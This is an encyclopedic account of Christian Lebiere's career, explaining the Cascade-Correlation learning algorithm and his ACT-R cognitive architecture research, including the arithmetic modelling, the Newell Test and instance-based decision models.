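# Christian Lebiere: his career from neural networks to the ACT-R cognitive architecture

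## Lebiere's career and his neural network work with Scott Fahlman

Christian Lebiere is a research professor in the Psychology Department at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. He works on cognitive architectures, which are theories, written as computer programs, of the fixed mechanisms a mind uses for every task. While a graduate student, he invented Cascade-Correlation, a neural network that adds units to itself as it learns, with the computer scientist Scott Fahlman. Since the early 1990s he has helped build ACT-R, the cognitive architecture that the psychologist John R. Anderson and others developed at Carnegie Mellon to simulate how people remember, think and act.

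### Career

According to Lifeboat's undated biography, *Dr. Christian Lebiere*, Lebiere graduated summa cum laude in computer science from the University of Liège in Belgium in 1986. He then earned two degrees at Carnegie Mellon, a master's in 1990, majoring in artificial intelligence, and a doctorate in 1998. The doctorate was from the School of Computer Science, but its subject was already psychological, an ACT-R model of how people do arithmetic.

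Lebiere worked first on neural networks. He and Fahlman introduced their method in *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, published in 1990 in the proceedings of the machine learning conference now known as NeurIPS. He turned to ACT-R at about the same time. In a conference note titled *ACT-R* (Lebiere, 2002), he dated the start of that work to 1990, but his more recent biographies give 1991. He and Anderson wrote the 1998 book on the theory, *The Atomic Components of Thought*.

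By 2002 Lebiere was a research scientist at the Human-Computer Interaction Institute in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. In December 2011 he was directing a group of seven other researchers, according to *The FMS Cognitive Modeling Group at Carnegie Mellon University* (IEEE Intelligent Informatics Bulletin, 2011). American defence and intelligence research agencies funded the group, whose projects ranged from robots to strategic games.

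Two speaker biographies from 2026, *Christian Lebiere* from the Université du Québec à Montréal and *Colloquium on March 18th* from Carleton University, list his current post in psychology. They also list him as a founding member of the International Conference on Cognitive Modeling, the Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures Society and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*. His latest work includes the Common Model of Cognition, an attempt to describe what different cognitive architectures have in common.

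### Neural networks and cognitive architectures

A neural network, or connectionist model, is a system of simple connected units that learns by changing the strengths, or weights, of its connections. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, often an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid. Input units hold the data and output units give the answer. A network may also have hidden units between them, each of which comes to detect some feature of the input. A network without hidden units can separate two classes of points only if a straight line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, divides them.

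The usual way to train hidden units is backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986. The program runs an example through the network, compares the output with the correct answer, and works backwards through the connections to calculate how the error would change if each weight changed slightly. It adjusts all the weights to reduce the error and repeats. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch.

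What such a network has learned is spread across its weights, which makes it hard for people to read. In symbolic AI, researchers instead write knowledge as explicit facts and rules, and the program reasons by applying the rules to the facts. The idea of a cognitive architecture came largely from symbolic AI. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, proposed it as a framework for combining separate findings about the mind into one working system. In the abstract of his talk at Carleton University, Lebiere described neural systems as strong in learning and generalization, and symbolic systems as strong in representation and inference. He has worked with both kinds of system, and Cascade-Correlation is entirely neural.

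### Why backpropagation was slow

Around 1990, a backpropagation network could need thousands of epochs to learn even a simple problem. In a longer technical report, also titled *The Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, Fahlman and Lebiere (1991) attributed this slowness to two problems but said there might be others.

They called one of them the step-size problem. Backpropagation finds the slope of the error at the current weights but not its curvature, so it gives the direction to move a weight but not the distance. Suppose there is only one weight, *w*, and the error is *cw*²/2, where *c* is the curvature. The slope is then *cw*, and the best value of *w* is 0. If each step subtracts the slope times a step size *h*, the new weight is *w*(1 − *hc*). A step size of 1/*c* reaches the minimum in one step, a much smaller one approaches it slowly, and anything above 2/*c* moves the weight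 further away each time. Choosing a good step size therefore requires knowing *c*.

Fahlman had already addressed this problem in 1988 with quickprop, a variant of backpropagation. For each weight, quickprop fits a parabola using the present and previous slopes of the error, then moves the weight to the parabola's minimum. If *g* is the present slope, *g*′ the previous slope and *d* the last change in the weight, the next change is *d* × *g*/(*g*′ − *g*). A single step rarely lands exactly on the error's minimum, because the error surface is not really a parabola and the method treats each weight as if the others were fixed, but the method works well when repeated many times.

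The other difficulty, the moving-target problem, is the one that Fahlman and Lebiere designed Cascade-Correlation to remove. In backpropagation all the hidden units change at once, so the task that the error signal defines for each unit keeps shifting. They described the result as "a complex dance among all the units". In their example, a network must handle two sub-tasks, A and B, and A causes more of the error. All the hidden units tend to move towards A. Once they have dealt with it, B is the only source of error left, so they all move towards B, and the error from A returns. The units eventually divide between the two sub-tasks, but this may take a long time.

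### How Cascade-Correlation works

Fahlman and Lebiere addressed this problem by training only one hidden unit at a time and keeping the rest of the network fixed.

1. Connect every input directly to every output, along with a bias input fixed at +1. Train these weights until the error stops falling.
2. Measure the error over the whole training set. If it is small enough, stop.
3. Otherwise create a pool of candidate units, typically four to eight, with different random starting weights. Each candidate receives signals from all the inputs and from every hidden unit already in the network. Its own output goes nowhere yet.
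4. Adjust the input weights of each candidate so that its value rises and falls with the remaining error as closely as possible.
5. When the candidates stop improving, install the best one as a hidden unit, discard the others, and freeze its input weights for good.
6. Retrain all the weights that lead to the outputs, then go back to step 2.

The candidates compete on a score *S*:

*S* = Σₒ | Σₚ (*V*ₚ − *V̄*)(*E*ₚₒ − *Ē*ₒ) |

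Here *p* indexes the training examples and *o* the outputs. *V*ₚ is the candidate's value on example *p*, *E*ₚₒ is the error remaining at output *o* (output minus target), and *V̄* and *Ē*ₒ are the averages over all examples. Despite the method's name, *S* is a covariance, not a correlation, because it omits the terms that would put every candidate on the same scale. Fahlman and Lebiere tried a true correlation in early versions and found the covariance usually worked better.

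The vertical bars denote absolute value, so the sign of the match doesn't matter. A candidate that is high wherever the output is too high is useful because a negative weight from it to the output lowers the output there. A candidate that is low in those places is just as useful with a positive weight.

To raise *S*, the program calculates the slope of *S* with respect to each of the candidate's input weights. That slope depends on the remaining error, the signal arriving over the connection, and the steepness of the candidate's own response curve. The program doesn't have to pass errors back through other hidden units, so it trains only one layer of weights at a time, using quickprop for both candidates and outputs. Because the installed units never change, it can store their values for each example instead of recomputing them.

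### A worked example: exclusive-or

Exclusive-or is the smallest problem that needs a hidden unit. With inputs and targets of −1 and +1, the target is +1 when the two inputs differ and −1 when they are the same. If the network has one linear output, which adds up its weighted inputs, the direct connections can do no better than output 0 every time, because the targets average zero and have no linear relation to either input. The table gives the remaining error and the values of two candidate hidden units, one that computes AND (+1 only if both inputs are +1) and one that copies the first input.

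| x1 | x2 | Target | Error | AND | Copy of x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The errors average 0. The AND candidate averages −0.5, so its distances from the average are −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying these by the errors gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, which add up to *S* = 2. For the copy of the first input, x1, the products are −1, 1, −1 and 1, so *S* = 0. That candidate is useless because the output already has a direct connection from x1.

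A score of 2 is also the ceiling for a single sigmoid unit with values between −1 and +1. Only a unit that computed exclusive-or by itself could score 4, and no sigmoid unit can do that. Once AND is in place, retraining the output weights gives

output = x1 + x2 − 2 AND − 1

which yields −1, +1, +1 and −1, the correct answer in all four cases. The weight on AND is negative because AND matched the error with a positive sign.

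Fahlman and Lebiere also tested exclusive-or, which they called two-input parity, and solved it with one hidden unit in an average of 24 epochs over five trials. Their hidden unit had a bell-shaped response instead of a sigmoid, so it could compute exclusive-or directly by responding when the two inputs cancel out.

### The two-spirals and parity tests

Their main test was the harder two-spirals problem, which Alexis Wieland of the MITRE Corporation devised. In this problem, 194 points form two interlocking spirals that each wind three times around the origin, and the network must tell from a point's two coordinates which spiral it lies on. Wieland's group needed 150,000 to 200,000 epochs to solve it with a modified form of backpropagation and never solved it with the standard form. Kevin Lang and Michael Witbrock did much better in 1988 with three hidden layers of five units, in which each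 unit received connections from all earlier layers.

Fahlman and Lebiere ran Cascade-Correlation on the problem 100 times, with eight candidates in the pool. Every run succeeded, producing networks with 12 to 19 hidden units. Training took an average of 1,700 epochs, including those spent on candidates.

| Method | Hidden units | Epochs | Connection crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation (Lang and Witbrock) | 15 | 20,000 | 1.1 billion |
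| Quickprop (Lang and Witbrock) | 15 | 8,000 | 438 million |
| Cascade-Correlation | 15.2 on average | 1,700 | 19 million |

A connection crossing is one multiplication and addition as a signal passes over one connection, in either direction. Crossings are a fairer measure than epochs because an epoch takes more computation in a large network than in a small one. Lang and Witbrock's network has 138 weights, so 20,000 epochs of 194 points, with a forward and a backward pass for each point, come to about 1.07 billion crossings, which agrees with the table. Cascade-Correlation needs no backward pass, runs many of its epochs while the network is still small, and reuses stored values. It therefore needs about 23 times less computation than quickprop, though only five times fewer epochs.

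The results are less one-sided on parity, a problem in which the network must tell whether an even or an odd number of its inputs are on. For eight inputs, Cascade-Correlation needed 357 epochs on average, against about 2,000 for backpropagation, but quickprop, Fahlman's earlier method, needed only about 86. Cascade-Correlation built a much smaller network, with four or five hidden units instead of 16. The quickprop figure appears in the technical report but not in the conference paper.

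Parity was also the only task used to test generalization, meaning performance on examples left out of training. With ten inputs there are 1,024 possible cases. In their conference paper, Fahlman and Lebiere reported 96% correct on the remaining cases after training on half of them, and 90% after training on a quarter, each averaged over four runs. These are good scores for parity, where changing any one input reverses the answer, so a method that copies the most similar known case gets almost everything wrong.

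Results on two artificial puzzles cannot establish how well a method will work on ordinary data. Neither puzzle contains noise or mislabelled examples, and Fahlman and Lebiere ran two-spirals without a separate test set, so a perfect score meant only that the network had fitted the 194 points. They picked the problem because it was extremely hard for backpropagation, which makes it a good test of speed but also biases the comparison against backpropagation. In their neural network textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) warned that two-spirals is unlike most real-world problems. They also noted that Cascade-Correlation can overfit, meaning it can learn accidents of the training data that do not carry over to new cases.

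Later results on recorded data support the warning about overfitting. Baluja and Fahlman (1994), in *Reducing Network Depth in the Cascade-Correlation Learning Architecture*, trained standard Cascade-Correlation to distinguish sonar echoes off a metal cylinder from echoes off a rock. It classified 75.5% of the test cases correctly. When they added weight decay, which keeps weights small during candidate training, accuracy rose to 85.6%. They also reported 89.6% on a set of spoken vowels, but this is little evidence that the network could recognize vowels, because they scored each of the 11 outputs separately. Only one output should be on at a time, so a network that left all of them off would have scored 90.9%.

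### Depth and later use

The most common complaint concerned the shape of the networks. Every new hidden unit receives signals from all the earlier ones, so each one adds a layer. The 2026 biographies call Cascade-Correlation a deep learning algorithm, which is literally true because its networks can have many layers. Fahlman and Lebiere considered this depth an advantage, because later units can build on the features that earlier ones detect. The design was a nuisance for engineers who wanted to put networks on chips, because a signal takes time to pass through the layers one after another and the number of connections into each new unit keeps growing.

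In *Connectivity and Performance Tradeoffs in the Cascade Correlation Learning Architecture* (1994), Phatak and Koren found that standard Cascade-Correlation produced networks averaging 31.2 layers deep on their version of two-spirals, which needed about twice as many hidden units as the original. When they changed the method to fill layers of 15 units each, the average depth fell to 6.3 in one version and 5.2 in another, but the networks used about 1.4 to 1.6 times as many weights and took longer to train. On problems with many inputs or outputs, such as recognizing spoken vowels and turning written English words into sounds, the layered networks were both shallower and smaller.

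Fahlman and Shumeet Baluja proposed a less drastic way to reduce the network's depth. They split the candidate pool in two. Half of the candidates received signals from every existing hidden unit, as before, and would start a new layer if installed. The other half received no signals from the deepest layer and would join that layer if installed. The program still installed the candidate with the best score, but it could first multiply the scores of the layer-starting candidates by a penalty factor. Lebiere and Fahlman had tried the same split earlier and had seen the depth fall, but they dropped the work after a few experiments and never published it.

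With a penalty factor of 0.8, the networks were generally two to five times shallower and generalized about as well as before. They were no smaller, because they had fewer connections per unit but more units. A harsher factor of 0.2 reduced the two-spirals networks from 13.4 hidden layers to 2 but increased the number of weights from 128 to 409. On a four-spirals problem, all but one of the runs at that setting failed to find a solution within 100 hidden units. Much of the depth was therefore unnecessary, but problems like the spirals needed some of it.

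Reed and Marks added the more basic objection that the unit that best matches the remaining error is not always the one that would reduce it most, and that frozen weights cannot be corrected later. The method therefore tends not to find the smallest network for a problem, and they suggested pruning the result. One benefit of freezing is that training on new data cannot erase features the network has already learned to detect.

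Cascade-Correlation did not replace backpropagation, which is used to train today's large language models, networks whose layout people choose beforehand. But it survived in smaller niches. Developmental psychologists, including Thomas Shultz, used it to model how children's concepts grow, a task that suits a network that adds units as it learns. At least one commercial statistics package, DTREG, still offers it. DTREG's page *Cascade Correlation Neural Networks* says the method is usually less accurate than two rival kinds of network on problems with fewer than a couple of thousand training cases, but handles large problems far better.

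Lebiere continued to use neural networks in his work on ACT-R. A publication list on the website of the ICCM, the cognitive modelling conference he helped to found, includes a 1993 paper with Anderson on building ACT-R's rule system out of connectionist parts. By 2011, according to the IEEE Intelligent Informatics Bulletin, his group was joining ACT-R, which made the decisions, to Leabra, a neural network system from the University of Colorado Boulder that handled perception. When ACT-R failed to recognize what Leabra had perceived, it created a label, and Leabra then trained on that label until the two systems agreed.

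## ACT-R: the long collaboration with John R. Anderson

The basic ideas of ACT-R predate Lebiere's involvement. Anderson published the first version, ACT, in 1976, and it already combined if-then rules with a memory in which facts become more or less active. In 1990 he argued that human memory suits its surroundings, because people most easily recall the facts they are most likely to need. He called this approach rational analysis, and it supplied the R in ACT-R, which he presented in a 1993 book. Lebiere joined while the theory was taking that form. He developed a neural network version, much of the software and a large model of mental arithmetic. He and Anderson developed the version they published in 1998.

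### How ACT-R works

A chunk is one item of factual knowledge, such as "3 + 4 = 7". It has labelled slots, in this case for the two numbers, the operation and the result. A production is an if-then rule that applies when its conditions match the current situation.

Anderson, Bothell and colleagues, Lebiere among them, described version 5.0 in *An Integrated Theory of the Mind* (2004). They divided the system into modules for jobs such as seeing, moving the hands, keeping track of goals and recalling facts. The modules work in parallel, but productions can read only their buffers, small stores that hold one chunk each. Answering "3 + 4" on a keyboard could go like this:

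1. The goal buffer holds the problem, with the result slot empty.
2. ACT-R compares every production with the buffers at once and selects one that matches: "If the goal is to add two numbers and there is no result, ask memory for a fact with those numbers." This cycle takes about 50 milliseconds.
3. The memory module searches its chunks in parallel and puts the most active match, "3 + 4 = 7", in the retrieval buffer.
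4. In another 50-millisecond cycle, a second production copies the 7 into the goal and tells the manual module to type it.

When several productions match, ACT-R picks the one with the highest utility. In versions from that period, utility was *PG* − *C*, where *P* is the estimated chance that the production will lead to the goal, *G* is the value of the goal and *C* is the expected cost. Random noise sometimes makes ACT-R pick a production with lower utility, which causes errors but also lets the model try other strategies. Practice can create new productions. If one production requests a fact and the next one uses it, ACT-R can merge them into a single rule, such as "If the problem is 3 + 4, answer 7", and skip the retrieval.

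ACT-R can fire only one production at a time, so two tasks should sometimes interfere with each other. In an experiment by Eric Schumacher and others, practised participants named the pitch of a tone aloud in 445 milliseconds and pressed a key to show the position of a visual signal in 279 milliseconds. When they did both tasks at once, the times were almost the same, at 456 and 283 milliseconds. Michael Byrne and Anderson reproduced this near-perfect multitasking in ACT-R. In their model, detecting the tone takes longer than detecting the position, so the two tasks usually need a production at different moments. The result shows that the experiment doesn't contradict the one-production limit, but it is weak evidence for the limit, because a theory without one would also predict little interference.

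### Activation and recall

Activation is a number attached to a chunk that sets how likely and how fast it is to be recalled. For chunk *i*, it is

*A*ᵢ = *B*ᵢ + Σⱼ *W*ⱼ*S*ⱼᵢ

*B*ᵢ is the base level, which depends on past use. The sum is the effect of context, where *W*ⱼ is the attention on item *j* in the current goal and *S*ⱼᵢ is the strength of the link from that item to the chunk. In the example, the 3 and the 4 both send activation to "3 + 4 = 7". Total attention is limited, so each item gets less when there are more of them. Anderson, Reder and Lebiere (1996) used this limit to explain why people find it harder to solve equations while holding a string of digits in mind.

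The base level is

*B*ᵢ = ln(Σₖ *t*ₖ⁻ᵈ)

where *t*ₖ is the time since the *k*th use and *d* is the rate of decay, normally 0.5. Each use therefore contributes one over the square root of its age. For a fact used 1, 4 and 9 seconds ago, the contributions are 1, 0.5 and 0.333, and the base level is ln(1.833), or about 0.61. A fact used once, 100 seconds ago, has a base level of ln(0.1), or about −2.30.

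If all *n* uses of a fact happened about *t* seconds ago, the base level is ln *n* − 0.5 ln *t*, so doubling the number of uses makes up for a delay four times as long. In Anderson's rational analysis, the base level estimates the log odds that a person will need the fact now. Forgetting is therefore reasonable, because old information tends to lose its relevance.

Two more equations turn activation into behaviour that an experimenter can measure. The probability of recall is

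*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*A* − τ)/*s*))

and the time it takes is

*T* = *F*e^(−*A*)

Here τ is the threshold for recall, *s* is the amount of noise and *F* converts activation into seconds. Suppose that context adds nothing, τ is −1, *s* is 0.5 and *F* is 1 second. The model recalls the recently used fact 96% of the time, typically in about 0.55 seconds. It recalls the older one only 7% of the time. Otherwise, the attempt fails after e¹, or about 2.7, seconds, which is the time it would take to recall a chunk exactly at the threshold.

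ACT-R can also recall the wrong chunk. With partial matching, a chunk that differs from the request loses some activation, but ACT-R can still retrieve it if it is similar enough or if noise raises its activation enough. Partial matching was important in Lebiere's arithmetic model and later in his work on blending, which combines several memories into one estimate.

### Building ACT-R from a neural network

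In 1993 Lebiere and Anderson described ACT-RN, an implementation of ACT-R built from standard neural network parts. They gave each type of chunk its own memory, based on a Hopfield network, which can complete a stored pattern from part of it. Separate groups of units represented each slot and the chunk's identity. To recall a sum, the network used the patterns for the two numbers to find the chunk's identity, then used the identity to fill in the missing result. Because the first match could be blurred, a further layer had one unit per chunk, and these units competed until one won. The number of rounds this took corresponded to ACT-R's retrieval time.

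A central memory held the current goal, and each production was a unit that responded to a particular pattern in that memory. The winning unit acted as a gate, opening connections between the central memory and one of the fact memories. To add 2 and 3, it let the two numbers through to the addition memory and then let the sum, 5, back into the goal.

This design limited what a production could do, because a gate can only check the goal and copy slot contents along existing routes. A rule in an ordinary computer program, by contrast, can search for elaborate patterns and store values in named variables. Lebiere and Anderson saw such limits as a useful guide to which rules a brain could plausibly carry out, and adopted simpler productions in the 1998 version of ACT-R.

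The network showed that connectionist parts could run a system of rules, but not that such a system would emerge from learning. Pavel Prudkov, a Russian researcher, later objected that Lebiere and Anderson had built in the slots and productions by hand. They replied to a similar worry by suggesting that the brain's structure supplies such constraints before learning begins.

### The software and the 1998 book

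ACT-R is both a theory and a program that other researchers use to build models. Lebiere wrote and maintained the core program through the 1990s, and Daniel Bothell later rewrote it as version 6. In 2008 Anderson and Lebiere gave the US Air Force a report, *Developing a Complete and Effective ACT-R Architecture*, on two and a half years of further development.

Anderson and Lebiere's 1998 book, *The Atomic Components of Thought*, set out ACT-R 4.0. The "atomic components" are chunks and productions, which they proposed as the smallest units of complex thinking. The book gave the equations for performance and learning and applied the same system to subjects including list memory, choice, analogy and scientific discovery. Other researchers contributed several chapters. Lebiere's chapter was on arithmetic, the subject of the thesis he completed that year.

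### Twenty years of arithmetic

People take longer and make more mistakes on 8 + 9 than on 2 + 3, even when they recall both answers from memory. The extra counting that larger sums require therefore can't fully explain the difference.

Lebiere's explanation was practice. As Davies (1999) set out in a summary of the thesis, Lebiere used frequency data in which people meet 0 + 0 about four times as often as 9 + 9, with the other sums in between. According to the base-level equation, four times as many uses spread over the same period add ln 4, or about 1.39, to a fact's activation. If nothing else differs, this cuts the retrieval time to a quarter. (Sums with a zero were an exception, because people show no size effect on them, and Lebiere gave the model a special rule for these.)

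The model began by counting. It stored each answer as a chunk, and practice strengthened the chunk until the model could recall it instead of counting. It also stored wrong answers, so if it miscounted 2 + 1 as 4, it might recall 4 later.

Researchers had often modelled children of different ages separately, each time with new parameter values and new assumptions about what the children knew. Lebiere instead simulated about 20 years of practice with one set of parameters. The model received around 2,000 additions and 2,000 multiplications a year, or about one problem every two hours, day and night. The simulation took about an hour and a half to run.

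Models in the thesis closely matched young children's accuracy on small sums. They also reproduced how people get faster over the school years and how the gap in speed between small and large problems shrinks. However, a version that used only recall improved too much on large problems. Multiplying by five was easier for the model than multiplying by neighbouring numbers, as it is for people, but the model did not reproduce people's advantage with even numbers. Davies noted that the accuracy and multiplication results had no statistical tests, so these matches are hard to compare with those of rival models.

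The model's clearest failure involved near-ties such as 6 + 7. Because it treated nearby numbers as similar, it often recalled 7 + 6 instead of 6 + 7, which still gave the right answer. It did not make the same harmless mistake with 2 + 9, because 2 and 9 were too different. The model therefore predicted that errors would be rarest close to ties such as 6 + 6 and would increase further away, a pattern that people do not show.

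The model also gave 8 as the answer to 1 + 8 too often, because the 8 in the problem activated the fact "1 + 7 = 8". Lebiere traced this to the way the model strengthened links between numbers and facts. He proposed strengthening links only from the numbers present when the problem was posed, not from the answer.

### Too many parameters?

A common complaint about ACT-R is that it has so many adjustable parameters that a researcher can make it fit almost anything. Lebiere responded in his thesis by pointing out that ACT-R modellers had come to treat the decay rate as fixed and to keep noise within a narrow range. He added that connectionist models consist almost entirely of adjustable parameters. That comparison is not quite fair, because a network learns most of its weights from examples, while an ACT-R modeller often chooses parameter values by hand.

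In *The dynamics of cognition*, Lebiere (1999) varied the model's parameters and reported that the values that best fitted the human data also gave the model its best performance. A noise setting of about 0.25, for instance, gave the best combination of speed and accuracy. The values therefore had some justification beyond the fit. Anderson and Lebiere later added that undergraduates in their classes were predicting people's absolute response times without estimating any parameters from the data.

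Fixing the numbers still leaves the modeller free to choose the productions and how the model represents a problem. Lebiere had to represent ties such as 6 + 6 differently from other sums to get them right. In *Modeling paradigms in ACT-R*, Taatgen, Lebiere and Anderson offered standard templates for building models, which reduce the modeller's freedom but do not remove it.

### The Newell Test

In 2003 Anderson and Lebiere proposed a way to judge a theory of the mind as a whole. Newell had listed the things a human cognitive architecture must be able to do. Anderson and Lebiere reduced his lists to 12 criteria, which they named the Newell Test. They applied the test to ACT-R and to "classical connectionism", by which they meant networks, with or without feedback loops, that learn through methods such as backpropagation.

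| Criterion | ACT-R | Classical connectionism |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Better | Mixed |
| Real-time performance | Best | Worse |
| Adaptive behaviour | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
| Coping with a changing world | Better | Mixed |
| Combining knowledge | Mixed | Worse |
| Natural language | Worse | Better |
| Consciousness | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Better | Better |
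| Development in childhood | Worse | Better |
| Evolution | Worst | Worst |
| Realization in the brain | Worse | Best |

The grades only compare results within each theory. Each theory received one "best", four "betters", two "mixeds", four "worses" and one "worst", so the table cannot show which theory is better overall. Anderson and Lebiere chose this scheme because they did not think they could credibly judge a contest that included their own theory.

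ACT-R did best on real-time performance because every step in a model has a duration. It also did well in changing environments. Lebiere, for example, had built a model of an air traffic controller in 2001 as part of an effort to predict when a task would overload a person. There was little evidence on how ACT-R handled vast knowledge, since nobody had tested a model with anything like as many facts as a person knows. ACT-R had only scattered models of language and no theory of speech, and Anderson and Lebiere did not know whether it could process sentences as fast as people do. They ranked language among connectionism's strengths, but remarked that connectionist models were hardly ready to take the SAT, the American college admissions test, which large language models can now do.

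The journal published 24 commentaries with the article. Several commentators, including the neural network researchers Stephen Grossberg and Ron Sun, thought classical connectionism was too easy a target, because other kinds of network could handle symbols or learn without overwriting old knowledge. Anderson and Lebiere admitted they had been wrong to say their definition covered the bulk of neural network models. They still thought it covered the core, and described ACT-R as a higher-level account of a nonclassical network.

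James McClelland, a leading connectionist, and three colleagues rejected the claim that their approach ignored symbols. They held that symbolic thought emerges from the activity of many simple units and that rules describe it only approximately. They illustrated this with Niels Taatgen and Anderson's ACT-R model of how children learn the English past tense, in which a child either recalls a particular past tense or applies the general "-ed" rule. Without having its mistakes corrected, the model reproduced the period when children say things like "breaked" after having used the correct form.

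McClelland and his colleagues objected that the model let only one production supply each answer, so irregular verbs gained nothing from resembling regular ones. In English, 59% of irregular past tenses end in a *d* or *t* sound, as "kept" does, and in a network the same connections can help produce both "liked" and "kept". Anderson and Lebiere accepted that the model represented speech sounds in too little detail and pointed to newer work that added more. But adding that detail does not by itself remove the one-production limit, which was also part of the objection.

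Other critics questioned whether the test could rule anything out. Prasad Tadepalli, a computer scientist, compared architectures to programming languages and argued that if an architecture can express any theory, a successful model is little evidence for it. Taatgen, himself an ACT-R researcher, wanted each criterion to exclude things people cannot do as well as include things they can. The psychologist Richard Young suggested asking how much a modeller has to force an architecture to produce the right behaviour, which should be little for tasks people find easy and more for tasks they find hard.

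Anderson and Lebiere thought Young's proposal improved on their own criterion for flexible behaviour. They also agreed with critics that ACT-R models needed too much preparation by hand before learning could begin, and said this was where ACT-R compared worst with connectionism. They rejected the idea of a pass mark, since the test was meant to show where a theory needed work. They suggested giving accurate predictions of experimental data half the weight in any final assessment.

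### SAL: joining ACT-R to Leabra

Correspondence to the brain was one of ACT-R's weaker criteria and connectionism's strongest. By 2004 Anderson and his colleagues had linked ACT-R's parts to brain regions. For example, they associated the retrieval buffer with part of the prefrontal cortex and the selection of productions with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Randall O'Reilly had started from neural networks and reached a similar overall layout with his system, Leabra.

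Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues presented a "Synthesis of ACT-R and Leabra" in *SAL* (2008). They argued that no single level of description captures the richness of behaviour, so researchers should use several together. In the first version, a Leabra vision network took over the work of ACT-R's visual module, identifying objects from raw images for the productions to use.

They demonstrated the combined system by having it control a character in a video game, where it searched rooms for a target object. The task needed both parts, since ACT-R could not recognize objects from raw images and the vision network could not plan a search. They were testing whether the link worked, and did not compare the system's behaviour in detail with people's. Herd, Szabados and colleagues (2014), again including Lebiere and O'Reilly, later used SAL to combine the two architectures' accounts of how people put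 movements in order, in *Integrating theories of motor sequencing in the SAL hybrid architecture*.

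## Decisions from remembered cases: the work with Cleotilde Gonzalez and others

Lebiere's arithmetic model solved 3 + 4 by retrieving a stored sum. In 2003 he, Cleotilde Gonzalez and Javier Lerch extended this idea from facts to choices. According to their theory, instance-based learning, people decide by recalling similar past cases and how they turned out. Gonzalez, who runs a Carnegie Mellon laboratory that studies decisions in changing situations, has continued to develop the theory, often with Lebiere.

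### How instance-based learning works

As Gonzalez and Lebiere explained in *Instance-Based Cognitive Models of Decision-Making*, an instance is a chunk that records a situation, a decision and the value of the result. A person facing a new decision goes through these steps:

1. Compare the situation with remembered ones.
2. Judge an option by the results of similar cases. If no similar case comes to mind, use a simple rule, such as choosing at random.
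3. Either consider another option or stop and take the best one so far. Under time pressure, the order in which a person considers the options can decide the outcome.
4. Act, and store the case with its expected value.
5. Once the result is clear, replace the expected value with the actual one.

The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had proposed a similar theory in 1995, in which people choose whatever worked best in similar past cases. Their theory does not explain why some cases come to mind and others don't. Instance-based learning explains this with ACT-R's activation equation, which makes recent, frequent and similar cases easier to recall.

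Gonzalez, Lerch and Lebiere tested the theory on a simulated water purification plant. Water arrived in different tanks in patterns the players did not know, and they had to treat it before a deadline. The ACT-R model began by considering options in random order and came to rely on its stored cases, including many that were only slightly similar to the current one. Over 18 trials, its average performance accounted for 90% of the variation in people's average performance (*r*² = .90). This was their best fit, and many theories of learning would predict a similar rise in performance.

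A simulated sugar factory gives more specific support. Players choose a workforce to reach a target output, but output in thousands of tons is twice the workforce in hundreds minus the previous output, usually with some random variation. If the last output was 5,000 tons, 600 workers produce 7,000 tons, and the same 600 workers then produce 5,000. Zoltan Dienes and Richard Fahey found that the people who controlled the factory best knew the least about how it worked. Dieter Wallach and Lebiere built a model with one rule for getting started and another for recalling past cases, and it matched people at least as well as Dienes and Fahey's own models. The model also explains Dienes and Fahey's finding, because a player who relies on remembered cases can do well without learning the formula.

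### Blending

Ordinary retrieval in ACT-R returns a single chunk, so it can only give an answer that is already in memory. In 1999 Lebiere proposed blending, which combines the outcomes of several remembered cases into one estimate. For numerical outcomes, the estimate is

*V* = Σᵢ *P*ᵢ*V*ᵢ, where *P*ᵢ = e^(*A*ᵢ/*t*) / Σⱼ e^(*A*ⱼ/*t*)

Here *V*ᵢ is the outcome of case *i*, *A*ᵢ is its activation and *P*ᵢ is its weight. The weights add up to 1. The most active case gets most of the weight when *t* is small, and the weights become almost equal as *t* grows.

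The formula is a special case of a rule that picks the answer that conflicts least with the remembered ones. For numbers, that means minimizing Σ*P*ᵢ(*V* − *V*ᵢ)². The slope of this sum is 2Σ*P*ᵢ(*V* − *V*ᵢ), which is zero when *V* equals the weighted average.

Suppose a person can take a sure 3 or a gamble that they remember as paying 4 or 0, and *t* is 0.35. If the memory of the 4 has an activation of 0.2 and the memory of the 0 has an activation of 0, the two terms are e^(0.2/0.35), or 1.77, and e^0, or 1. The 4 gets a weight of 1.77/2.77, or 0.64, so the gamble seems to be worth 2.56.

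| Activation of the 4 | Activation of the 0 | Weight of the 4 | Estimated value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.64 | 2.56 | Sure 3 |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.85 | 3.39 | Gamble |

In the second row, the memory of the 0 has faded. At ACT-R's usual decay rate, a memory of a single event loses 0.4 in activation when it becomes about 2.2 times as old. The memory of the 4 can stay strong if the person wins again. If the gamble pays 4 seven times in ten, its average payoff is 2.8, so taking it is a mistake. The person makes this mistake without any change in goals or attitude to risk.

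A low estimate of a gamble can be harder to correct than a high one, because someone who avoids the gamble after a bad result gets no new results from it. The low estimate may then persist and look like a dislike of risk. In *Instance-Based Decision Making Model of Repeated Binary Choice* (2007), Lebiere, Gonzalez and Martin applied the theory to repeated choices between two options.

Mitsopoulos, Somers and Lebiere showed in *Instance-based cognitive modeling* that blending is essentially kernel smoothing, a standard statistical method that estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones and giving nearby points more weight. Blending is a theory of memory because its weights also depend on how recently and how often a person encountered each case.

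### Repeated games

In rock-paper-scissors, the safest strategy according to game theory is to play at random. People are bad at being random but good at noticing patterns, so in *A Dynamic ACT-R Model of Simple Games*, Lebiere and West (1999) built a model that looked for patterns in its opponent's moves. It recalled the most active sequence that began with the opponent's latest moves, used it to predict the next move, and played whatever would beat that move. Lebiere and West took the model's noise setting from Lebiere's arithmetic model.

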